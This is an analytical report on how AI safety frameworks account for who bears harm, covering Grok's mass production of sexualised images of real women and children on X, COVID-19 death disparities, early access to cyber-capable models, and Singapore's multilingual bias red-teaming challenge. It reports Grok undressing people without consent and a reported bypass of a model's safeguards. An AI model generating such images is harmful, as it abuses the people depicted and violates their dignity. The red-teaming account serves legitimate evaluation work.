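In August 2025, xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content to Grok's own website, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit. In December, xAI gave all users tools for generating and editing images, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). xAI also owned X and had built Grok into the site. Without having to bypass any safeguard, anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the altered picture in the same conversation.

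On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying users. Verified users had made 22% of the images, so the limit would have cut the number of images by about 78% if their habits hadn't changed. A week later, X announced that nobody could ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from around half at the end of December to below 10% on 13 and 14 January.

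After the restrictions, Grok's account still put women in leotards, and its app and website still made sexual images in private. A male reporter at The Verge found that Grok would undress him too, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Months later, WIRED found sexualised fakes of famous women on xAI's image service, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

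### How many images

Three teams used AI models to classify large numbers of the images and had people check some of the results. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images, collected for AI Forensics without filtering for content. The Times analysed 525,000. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000.

| Team | Dates of images | What they counted | Share of images |
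|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

These results agree better than they seem to. Women in minimal attire account for about 42% of all images in Bouchaud's sample, close to the Times figure. The Times estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, while the CCDH's estimate of 3 million covers sexualised images of anyone.

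The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's sample counts, which are enough to calculate a margin of error. For a share p of a random sample of n images, the 95% margin is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

- All sexualised images: 12,995 of 20,000 = 65.0% ± 0.7 points, or about 3.00 million ± 30,000
- Sexualised images of children: 101 of 20,000 = 0.51% ± 0.10 points, or about 23,300 ± 4,500

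These margins cover only sampling error. Bouchaud checked by hand the images that seemed to show people aged 18 or under and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire. That is less than a third of the 101 the CCDH found in a sample of the same size. Both counts could be right, because the dates and definitions differ, but the uncertainty about the number of children is much larger than the margin.

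The CCDH also counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and its definition didn't depend on consent, so some of the 3 million images may show adults who had agreed to them. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, looked for non-consensual sexualised images and found roughly one a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The CCDH's total works out at about 190 a minute. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and based it only on images it observed on the first day of the surge.

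### Exposure by sex and age

Bouchaud's data are the best for comparing the sexes, because they give figures for both. Of the 20,000 images, 94% showed a person. Of those, 55% showed someone in minimal attire, and 81% of these showed women. If each image showed one person, and everyone who didn't look like a woman was a man, the numbers are:

- Images of people in minimal attire = 20,000 × 0.94 × 0.55 = 10,340
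- Women = 10,340 × 0.81 ≈ 8,375
- Men = 10,340 − 8,375 = 1,965

As with air pollution, the exposure ratio divides one group's average exposure by the other's:

Ratio = (8,375 ÷ women at risk) ÷ (1,965 ÷ men at risk) ≈ 4.3 × (men at risk ÷ women at risk)

Nobody has published the number of women and men at risk, and the ratio depends on who belongs in those groups.

| People considered at risk | Share who are women | Exposure ratio |
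|---|---|---|
| The general population | 50% | 4.3 |
| X users, if 40% were women (an invented figure) | 40% | 6.4 |
| People shown in Grok's images | 74% | 1.5 |

Bouchaud's data supply the denominator only for the last ratio, but that ratio is the least useful. Many users asked for a picture of a woman in order to undress her, and dividing by the number of pictures leaves that choice out. A ratio of at least 4 is a more sensible estimate, though it measures clothing rather than harm, so an image of a footballer in shorts could count the same as one in which a stranger has stripped a schoolteacher to her underwear.

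The women also looked younger than the men, with a median apparent age of 22.5 compared with 31.5. About 92% of the women seemed to be under 30, compared with 40% of the men. These ages are a vision model's guesses. Some teenagers asked Grok for harmless pictures of themselves, such as one as a ballerina, and other users then asked for sexualised or degrading versions.

The number of different people in the images is also missing, so nobody can calculate a woman's chance of being a victim. MrDeepfakes, a site for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 each. At that rate, the 1.8 million images of women would show about 160,000 women. But public figures appeared in only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample, so there may have been fewer images of each woman and many more victims. X has the data to work out the number. *Sexualized images on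 X*, by AlgorithmWatch's Marsh, reports that the company has also obstructed outsiders who study such images.

The ratio would fall if a safeguard protected women but not men, or if it removed thousands of milder images but left the most abusive ones in place. As with pollution, the ratio is informative only alongside the totals.

### Effects on the people pictured

The evidence on victims covers image-based sexual abuse in general, which includes sharing real photographs without consent and threatening to share them. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a paper on forensic investigations, cites a survey of 16,000 people in which 22.6% had ever experienced such abuse, including 38.5% of LGBTQ+ participants and 33% of people under 35. Younger people have had fewer years in which to experience it, so their higher rate suggests that the abuse has become more common, or that older people are less likely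 to recognise or report it.

A survey like this can show who reports abuse but not how much harm the abuse did. *Traces of Abuse* also describes extensive effects on victims, including mistrust of strangers and changes in their online behaviour. No published study appears to have followed the women in Grok's images. To measure the harm, researchers would need to compare these women over time with similar women whose pictures nobody had altered, and to distinguish a single bikini edit from weeks of harassment.

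Exposure figures can also understate the harm when women change their behaviour. If women respond by removing their photographs or leaving X, users will make fewer images of them and the figures will fall, even though having to withdraw also harms these women.

### Deaths, dollars and capabilities

Sexualised images were outside the main concerns of xAI's August 2025 safety framework, and a broader framework with a threshold in deaths or dollars would probably have missed them too. The 1.8 million images would have to cause about $111,000 each in economic damage to reach OpenAI's threshold, taken as $200 billion. Virginia is asking a court for $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. At that amount per image, the total would be $4.5 billion, about 2% of OpenAI's threshold. California's law counts only property damage in its $1 billion test, which excludes damage to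 a woman's reputation.

A lower dollar threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the total depends almost entirely on the price someone puts on humiliation. If courts based that price on lost earnings, an image of a well-paid actress would count for more than an image of a schoolgirl.

Capability thresholds are a poor fit for a different reason. Virginia argues that most major AI developers designed their products to prevent sexualised images, while xAI declined to. If that is right, Grok differed from other models more in its weak safeguards and its place on a huge social network than in its skill at editing pictures. A capability test would not have measured either. By January, Conger and colleagues had quoted the CCDH's chief executive as saying that earlier "nudifying tools" had never had Grok's distribution or ease of use.

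### Other units of harm

A company could count the people affected, which avoids putting a monetary value on dignity but treats a woman in one altered picture the same as a woman in a hundred. Counting images would treat a hundred pictures of one woman the same as one picture each of a hundred women. A company that holds the images could fairly easily publish both numbers by sex and age.

A safety framework could also count violations of rights. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes the case as a direct harm to people's rights and dignity. A single victim would be enough for a harm to count, which helps small groups that a threshold of thousands excludes. But this approach doesn't help a company with limited staff decide which violations to prevent first, or when to switch a feature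 off. X, for example, took eight days to restrict the tool despite its "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity.

A release rule would need a numerical limit on failures. For example, testers could try to obtain sexualised images of women, men and children before launch, and the company could refuse to release the tool if its failure rate exceeded the limit for any of the three groups. The limit would have to reflect the expected volume, because a failure rate of 0.1% across 4.4 million images in nine days would produce 4,400 failures. Google already required Gemini 3 Pro to meet child safety thresholds before launch.

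A separate policy without a release threshold seems to offer much less. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. According to AI Forensics, this committed xAI to identifying risks from such material and from non-consensual intimate images.

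### What brought change, and when

| Response | Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X limits Grok's image tools on the site to paying users | 8 January | Far fewer images |
| Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok | 12 January | Temporary bans |
| Britain's regulator, Ofcom, investigates X | 12 January | No provisional finding by mid-October |
| X announces a ban on requests for real people in revealing clothing | 15 January | Grok's account mostly ignores bikini requests; app and website unaffected |
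| European Commission investigates X | 26 January | Still open in early December |
| Virginia and Oregon sue | 23 November | Cases at an early stage |
| New Mexico sues | 1 December | Case at an early stage |
| EU ban on "nudification" systems takes effect | 2 December | Too early to tell |

X's own restrictions worked fastest, but X introduced them under official pressure. French authorities had opened an investigation on 2 January, and the Commission ordered X to preserve its Grok records on the day X restricted the tools. It is hard to say how much X would have done without that pressure. By the time X restricted the tools, users had already made most of the 4.4 million images, so even the fastest measure came too late for most of the victims.

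Regulators have been slower partly because the law treats a social network and a chatbot differently. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It can investigate pictures on X, but not the same pictures when Grok's standalone service makes them, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explained. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). So far the clearest result of the case is that X closed a gap in its age checks for pornography, which was not directly related to the reports that prompted the investigation.

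In the United States, the dispute is largely over who made the images. In July, xAI sued a user for the first time, accusing a South Carolina man of making child abuse images with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). The company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that people who attempt this should face prosecution. They should, but suing them one at a time does not replace building a tool that refuses the request. New Mexico's complaint alleges that Grok made "dozens" of sexualised images of adults and children in the state without their consent (MadRobot, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*).

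The EU's new ban is the closest of these laws to a release threshold. It bars providers from putting an AI system on the market without adequate safeguards against making such material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, 2026, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*).

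For adults, the ban applies to realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or of sexually explicit activities, made without that person's explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It sets no minimum number of victims and does not require a financial loss. However, many of the pictures on X showed women in bikinis, which may not meet that definition. A picture that removed a Muslim woman's hijab would not meet it either, and AI Forensics gives this as an example of an intimate image that laws on explicit material do not cover.

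## Who died of COVID-19 and who gets protection from AI cyberattacks

The catastrophes that safety frameworks do cover would also hurt some people much more than others. COVID-19, Anthropic's benchmark for the most dangerous new weapons, is a good example because researchers have closely studied whom it hurt most. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the comparison concerns deaths, economic losses or something else.

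### Deaths by country income

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* explains that the figure includes people who died of the disease and people who died of other causes because hospitals were too full to treat them. The estimate also subtracts deaths that the pandemic prevented, such as those on the roads.

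Middle-income countries had 81% of the excess deaths and high-income countries 15%, which leaves about 4% for low-income countries. These shares are hard to interpret on their own because far more people live in middle-income countries. The rates below use rounded populations.

| Country income group | Share of excess deaths | Population | Excess deaths per 100,000 people over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
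| High | 15% | 1.2 billion | 190 |
| Upper-middle | 28% | 2.5 billion | 170 |
| Lower-middle | 53% | 3.3 billion | 240 |
| Low | 4% | 0.7 billion | 85 |

The poorest countries seem to have done best, but they have young populations, and the South China Morning Post reports that 82% of the people who died were over 60. The upper-middle group includes China, which had very few excess deaths in those two years, so the group's average is much lower than the rates in countries such as Brazil and South Africa.

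The figures are also least certain in the poorest countries. Michigan Public (2022) reported that official COVID-19 deaths were much closer to excess deaths in rich countries than in poorer ones, where the WHO often had to fill gaps with statistical models. Worldwide, excess deaths were about three times the reported number. In the WHO's South-East Asia region, which includes India, excess deaths exceeded reported deaths by 6 million, according to Devex. A WHO official told Devex that when countries undercount, "we may miss targeting the interventions where they are needed most".

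A company that used COVID-19 as its benchmark would have to choose among roughly 5 million reported deaths, the WHO's estimate of 14.9 million, and the University of Washington's estimate of 18.2 million. Most of the people missing from the lowest figure lived outside rich countries.

### Adjusting for age

In the United States, white people had a slightly higher death rate from COVID-19 than Black people and a much higher one than Latino people. But white Americans are older on average, and the disease was far more dangerous to the old. *The color of coronavirus* (Gawthrop, 2023) noted that the risk of death was 140 times as high for people aged 75 to 84 as for those aged 18 to 29.

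A difference in age between two groups can hide a difference in their risk. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100,000 people, and group B's death rate is twice group A's at every age.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 70,000 | 90,000 |
| People aged 65 and over | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Death rate under 65 (per 100,000) | 50 | 100 |
| Death rate at 65 and over (per 100,000) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
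| Total deaths | 335 | 290 |

Group B has fewer deaths because it has fewer old people. To remove this effect, statisticians apply each group's death rates to the same standard population:

Age-adjusted rate = Σ(wₐ × rₐ)

Here wₐ is the share of the standard population in age band a, and rₐ is the group's death rate in that band. If 80% of the standard population is under 65:

- Group A = 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 240 per 100,000
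- Group B = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 2,000 = 480 per 100,000

The adjusted rate for group B is twice that for group A, as it should be. Gawthrop adjusted American deaths up to September 2023 in the same way, but with many more age bands.

| Group | Crude deaths per 100,000 | Age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 | Adjusted rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 498 | 614 | 1.95 |
| Latino | 281 | 513 | 1.63 |
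| Pacific Islander | 379 | 510 | 1.62 |
| Black | 379 | 493 | 1.57 |
| White | 386 | 315 | 1.00 |
| Asian | 186 | 228 | 0.72 |

Latino Americans' crude death rate is 27% lower than white Americans', but their adjusted rate is 63% higher. The figure for Indigenous people is probably too low, because death certificates often record their race wrongly. Gawthrop cites research suggesting that their true rate is around 34% higher, which would raise the adjusted figure to about 820.

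Age-adjusted rates are used to compare risks, not to count deaths. A health department deciding how many hospital beds a town needs should use the crude rate, because an older town will have more seriously ill people. To find out whether a 50-year-old's chance of dying depends on race, the department needs the adjusted rate.

The gaps also changed during the pandemic. *Provisional COVID-19 Age-Adjusted Death Rates, by Race and Ethnicity*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compared each group's death rate with that of multiracial people, who had the lowest rate. Between 2020 and 2021 this ratio fell by 40.2% for Black people and 14% for white people. The ratio of Black to white death rates therefore fell by about 30% (1 − 0.598 ÷ 0.86). A forecast based on the first few months would have overstated the later inequality.

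### Exposure, vulnerability and care

A group may die at a higher rate because more of its members catch the disease, because they were less healthy beforehand, or because they get worse treatment. Infection data help separate the first cause from the other two. *COVID-19 Cases, Deaths, and Vaccinations by Race/Ethnicity as of Winter 2022*, by the American health research group KFF, reported age-adjusted risks of infection and death relative to those of white people. Dividing a group's relative risk of death by its relative risk of infection gives a rough measure of how much deadlier each infection was than among white people.

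| Group | Risk of infection | Risk of death | Deaths per infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.1 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.3 |

On these figures, extra exposure accounts for most of the gap for Hispanic people. A meat-packer who shares a small flat with five relatives has more chances to catch a virus than an accountant who works from home. American Indian and Alaska Native people were also more exposed, and each infection was about a third more likely to kill them. Diabetes, a long journey to hospital, or both could explain this, but the figures can't distinguish between them. The calculation also relies on recorded infections, so it overstates how deadly the disease was in any group whose members found it harder to get a test.

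An engineered pathogen might have quite different victims from COVID-19, which largely spared children. The 1918 influenza, for example, killed many healthy young adults. An attacker could also choose where to release a pathogen, perhaps in a rich capital with a busy airport. The American death rates are therefore a poor guide to which groups would suffer most. They are more useful for identifying what a company should look at, since crowded housing, work that people can't do at home and distant hospitals would make most infectious diseases worse.

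### The first users of Claude Mythos Preview

AI cyberattacks have not caused a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, so there are no death rates to compare. But in 2026 AI companies had to decide who should get protection first. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of software flaws the developers didn't know about. Because finding such flaws could also help attackers, Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

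Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names the launch partners, which include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. All of them are American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, which it priced at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

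On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries and said that power, water and healthcare had not been well represented in the first group. It didn't name the countries. Citing the Financial Times, The Bridge Chronicle's *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand* listed 14 countries. India was the only one that wasn't rich, and none was in Africa or Latin America.

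Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by this measure is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with a few licences, but it favours suppliers to large markets. An attack that disabled every computer in Kenya would affect about 54 million people, well short of 100 million. A Kenyan hospital would still benefit if Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows, but that wouldn't protect it from flaws in software that only Kenyan hospitals used.

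### Europe's five-month wait

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait even though it serves some of the world's richest countries. Anthropic and the European Commission held four or five meetings in the spring, and Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press their case, according to The Next Web. In May, Anthropic turned down a meeting with ENISA and members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. That same month, OpenAI offered the EU access to its own new model, the IAPP reported.

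Anthropic agreed around the end of May to give ENISA access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The terms were still under negotiation. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* explained that one question was how much access the American company could gain to EU systems when European bodies used the model. So part of the delay may have come from Europe's own caution.

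On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, the newer version, and Fable 5, a version for the general public with more safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. It understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but argued that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too.

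*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early users, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the preview version, while ENISA lost its promised access. The order also affected American users, including the National Security Agency, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Nextgov, 2026), which also mentioned a "rocky" rollout to another American cybersecurity agency.

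Within three weeks the government had lifted the restrictions, first for about 100 American organisations and then for everyone. But Anthropic initially restored access to Mythos only for American organisations. Australian security agencies, which had received a preview two weeks before the ban, were still waiting for access in July, according to Information Age.

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced the first version. OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA still didn't have Mythos 5.1, the latest version.

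In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If the six-month estimate was right, defenders who got Mythos in April had about eight months to prepare, and ENISA had three.

### OpenAI's offer to water companies and small banks

OpenAI also limited the most dangerous abilities of its Astra model. According to Fortune (2026), only a small group of testers had full access to them, including the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name the companies. The safer version went first to organisations in its Daybreak cyber defence programme and was due to reach paying customers within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

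But OpenAI did more for poorly funded defenders than Anthropic had done at launch. On 3 September, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, with priority for water and electricity companies, state and local governments, small banks, charities and open-source maintainers. The programme would start in the United States. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI described its work for NATO in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. It had also offered access to Ukraine, where, according to OpenAI, attackers had targeted hospital systems.

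The billion dollars is credit for OpenAI's own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, and OpenAI wants organisations to use it within six months. These terms suit a bank with a security team better than a village water company whose only technician also repairs the pumps. The offer does include training, and OpenAI is running a pilot with an American information-sharing network for public bodies.

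| Group | What the companies offered | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Anthropic added healthcare partners in June; OpenAI's pilot network includes public hospitals | The pilot starts with other public bodies and water systems |
| Small firms | Security tools built on publicly available models; some may qualify for OpenAI's credits | Little help with the staff time needed to use them |
| Open-source maintainers | $4 million in donations from Anthropic; a place on OpenAI's priority list | Volunteers have to check a flood of reported flaws |
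| Poorer countries | Anthropic reportedly included India; OpenAI promised to expand to partner countries | No African country among those named |

OpenAI had also given credits for open-source security earlier in the year. The first recipients were security companies such as Semgrep and Trail of Bits, according to Developments Today's *A cyber defense program built around controlled access*, so volunteer maintainers benefited only indirectly.

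### For and against narrow access

The main argument for limiting access is that each new user adds another way for the model to leak. Suppose every organisation with access had a 0.1% chance each year of letting an attacker in. With 50 organisations, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 5%. It would rise to 18% with 200 organisations and 86% with 2,000, the number OpenAI had already approved for Daybreak (though not for its most sensitive tools). A leak could hurt the people wider access was meant to protect.

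Giving only a few organizations access to Mythos can also protect far more people than those with access. If the Linux Foundation uses it to repair a widely used program, a clinic in Malawi can install the repair without having access to the model. Giving the clinic access might achieve less, since it probably has nobody to investigate the results.

Fixing flaws in shared software protects only the people who use that software and install the updates. It can increase the danger for users who haven't updated, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. A large bank might update its computers overnight, while a rural hospital has to wait for the maker of its scanner to approve the change.

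Narrow access also gives a few companies and one government control over other countries' defences. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI governance depends on who gets early warning and can prepare before a risk spreads. The June order supports this argument. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observed that the order excluded even defenders in allied countries. A country with less influence than Australia would have had little chance of an exception.

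The case for a short list is strongest in the first few weeks, when a handful of companies can repair the software most people use. It weakens as other developers catch up. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that it was expanding access as fast as it safely could.

### Whether protection reached everyone else

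By June, Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is good evidence that the model was useful to the partners, but it doesn't show how many people became safer. Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws, not finding them.

A software fix protects only those who install it. Suppose software makers fixed 6,000 of 10,000 flaws, and large companies installed 90% of the fixes while small clinics installed 40%. The companies would be safe from 5,400 of the flaws and the clinics from 2,400. The benefits plausibly spread widely, but there appears to be no published data on how these figures differ between sectors or countries, and no study comparing attacks on organisations with and without early access.

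Capability thresholds don't fill this gap. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but a weaker model might be able to break into a hospital running ten-year-old software. The people with the worst defences could therefore be in danger well before a model is rated Critical. The safeguards for the lower High level might help them, but that level doesn't depend on who would be attacked either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra also doesn't discuss which organisations or countries would be most at risk.

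### A distributional line in a risk report

A company can include a catastrophe in its safety framework, test for it and delay a model because of it without working out who would suffer most. It could correct this by adding a short statement of how the harm would be distributed to its reports on each model's risks.

| Question | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Who would suffer most? | Expected deaths by age, income and country, with crude and age-adjusted rates | Expected days without essential services, by sector and country |
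| Why? | Crowded homes, poor health, distant hospitals | Old software, few security staff, no backups |
| Who gets protection first? | Groups and countries first in line for tests, vaccines and treatment | Organisations with access to the model, by type and country, and how long others have waited |
| Does it reach everyone else? | Share of each group protected | Share of flaws repaired, and of repairs installed |

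For a cyber-capable model, such a statement might estimate that an attack would close a large city hospital for two days and a rural one for three weeks. It might add that 40 city hospitals had early access to the model and no rural ones did. (These figures are invented.) The company could respond without changing its capability threshold, by offering rural hospitals help with updates or by working first on the software those hospitals have in common.

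Many of the estimates would be guesses, especially for a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. A company could give a range of scenarios, including one in which the disease is as dangerous to children as to the old. It already has to make such assumptions to judge whether an attack could kill thousands of people. The figures on access don't require forecasting, because the company knows who applied, whom it accepted and how long each applicant waited.

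A detailed list of badly defended hospitals would also help attackers. Anthropic already removes sensitive details from its published Risk Reports, so it could publish figures for broad groups, such as all the rural hospitals in a region, and give the details only to outside reviewers.

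## Risks defined by the people exposed to them

A company could publish who would suffer from each catastrophe it studies and still decide alone which catastrophes to study. Community-based risk definition gives the people exposed to a hazard some say in that decision. California tried this when it revised its pollution score, and Singapore used a version of it to test AI models for cultural bias.

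### What residents changed in California's pollution score

Before publishing a draft of CalEnviroScreen 5.0, OEHHA worked on it with eight community organisations, because communities had asked for an earlier and more direct role. Anyone could then comment on the draft, in writing or at seven public workshops. CalEnviroScreen has helped direct $9.2 billion of state climate funds to disadvantaged communities and other priority groups, according to CalEPA's *California releases CalEnviroScreen 5.0 to identify and prioritize pollution-burdened communities* (2026).

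| Proposal | Result | OEHHA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Count diabetes and small sources of toxic air pollution | Added | Communities made these a priority, and statewide data existed |
| Show active and idle oil wells separately on the map | Done | Commenters wanted to tell them apart |
| Count climate hazards such as extreme heat | Postponed; evaluation starts in 2027 | They don't fit the state's definition of cumulative impacts |
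| Count cancer | Not added | Neither OEHHA nor its partners thought the local data good enough |
| Count abandoned oil and gas wells | Refused | Too little evidence of harm to neighbours |
| Use readings from residents' own air monitors | Not for now | The state's air quality estimates rely on official monitors |

All eight organisations named climate risk as a priority for future versions, and many commenters wanted OEHHA to include it sooner. OEHHA replied that it might consider widening its definition of cumulative impacts. Until it does, its 2005 definition limits what residents can add. OEHHA also requires data for every census tract in the state before it adds a hazard. This is reasonable for a statewide ranking, but it excludes hazards that nobody has measured, which are often the ones residents most want to raise. Some commenters asked OEHHA to count the effects of data centres, for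 example, but it has promised only to review the idea.

OEHHA described itself as the "ultimate decision-maker" throughout. Ivana Castellanos, who works for one of the eight partners, said that the agency's repeated meetings made her group feel it had "really considered our feedback". CalEPA chose that comment for its own press release. Outside the partnership, more than 2,500 people signed a letter asking the state to fix the scores, according to Brightline Defense's *Bay Area Unites to Fix CalEnviroScreen!*

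### How the Singapore challenge worked

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the technology industry, organised a red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. Participants deliberately looked for faults in AI models. As IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) explains, most tests of bias reflect the concerns of North America and Western Europe.

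IMDA asked a partner institute in each of nine countries (China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam) to find participants. The 54 people who came to Singapore were mostly experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December.

Two weeks before the event, the participants met in online workshops to decide what to test. They started with nine kinds of bias, based largely on the American test BBQ, and each gave at least ten examples from their own country. Each country's group then voted for its three greatest concerns. Gender, geography and social class were each among the top three in five countries. Indian participants put caste first, although BBQ doesn't cover it. The Vietnamese group chose age because it was worried about bias against the young, who get less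 respect than older people in Vietnamese society.

IMDA and Humane Intelligence turned the votes into five categories, including one for country-specific biases. Participants then tested four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore built for Southeast Asian languages. Each country's participants received three of the four, labeled with code names.

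The participants had to write as ordinary users would, without trying to hack the models. They flagged any answer that seemed biased and gave a reason, and a trained annotator accepted or rejected the flag. Participants earned three points for finding bias with one prompt, two points with two prompts and one point with three.

One participant asked the model to write a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use, and to choose suitable names. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. Each choice matched a local stereotype that a tester in California could easily have missed.

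### Results in English and regional languages

At the event in Singapore, participants flagged 2,209 answers, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. Participants got 86% of the accepted answers with only one prompt each.

| Kind of bias | Flagged answers accepted, English | Flagged answers accepted, regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Geography or national identity | 48.9% | 64.8% |
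| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Social class | 46.2% | 66.2% |
| Specific to a country | 44.3% | 77.3% |
| All | 49.2% | 67.2% |

The category for country-specific biases had the lowest acceptance rate in English and the highest in regional languages. This suggests that a test in English can miss the concerns people raise for themselves, although the category was the smallest, with 198 flagged answers in total. IMDA judged that the models did worse than in English in every regional language except Mandarin and Hindi.

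These percentages are the share of flagged answers that graders accepted, so they don't measure how often the models gave biased answers. A participant who flagged ten answers and had seven accepted would have a rate of 70%, whether it took 20 prompts or 1,000 to find those ten. IMDA's staff and associates marked the English answers, while an annotator from each country marked the regional ones, so stricter marking in English could explain part of the gap. IMDA treats the results as indicative and mentions that participants' language skills may have influenced them.

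Some of the accepted answers are also weak evidence of bias. A few participants made a model choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime, and IMDA suspects that the models sometimes just picked the group mentioned first. Swapping the order would have tested this.

### What developers did with the findings

IMDA recommended that developers state which languages their models handle well, test safeguards in several languages, and hire people who know the relevant cultures. It did not report that any developer had changed a model as a result. Anthropic, Cohere and Meta supported the exercise and may have used the data privately.

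Governments had the more definite plans. IMDA intended to build automated tests from the data because human testing and marking are expensive. India's national AI programme was considering a similar exercise covering more of the country's languages.

IMDA ran the challenge again in 2026, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries. This time it tested whether models leaked confidential data, and IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that performance again varied between languages. That is useful to test, but the second round didn't measure whether newer models had become less biased.

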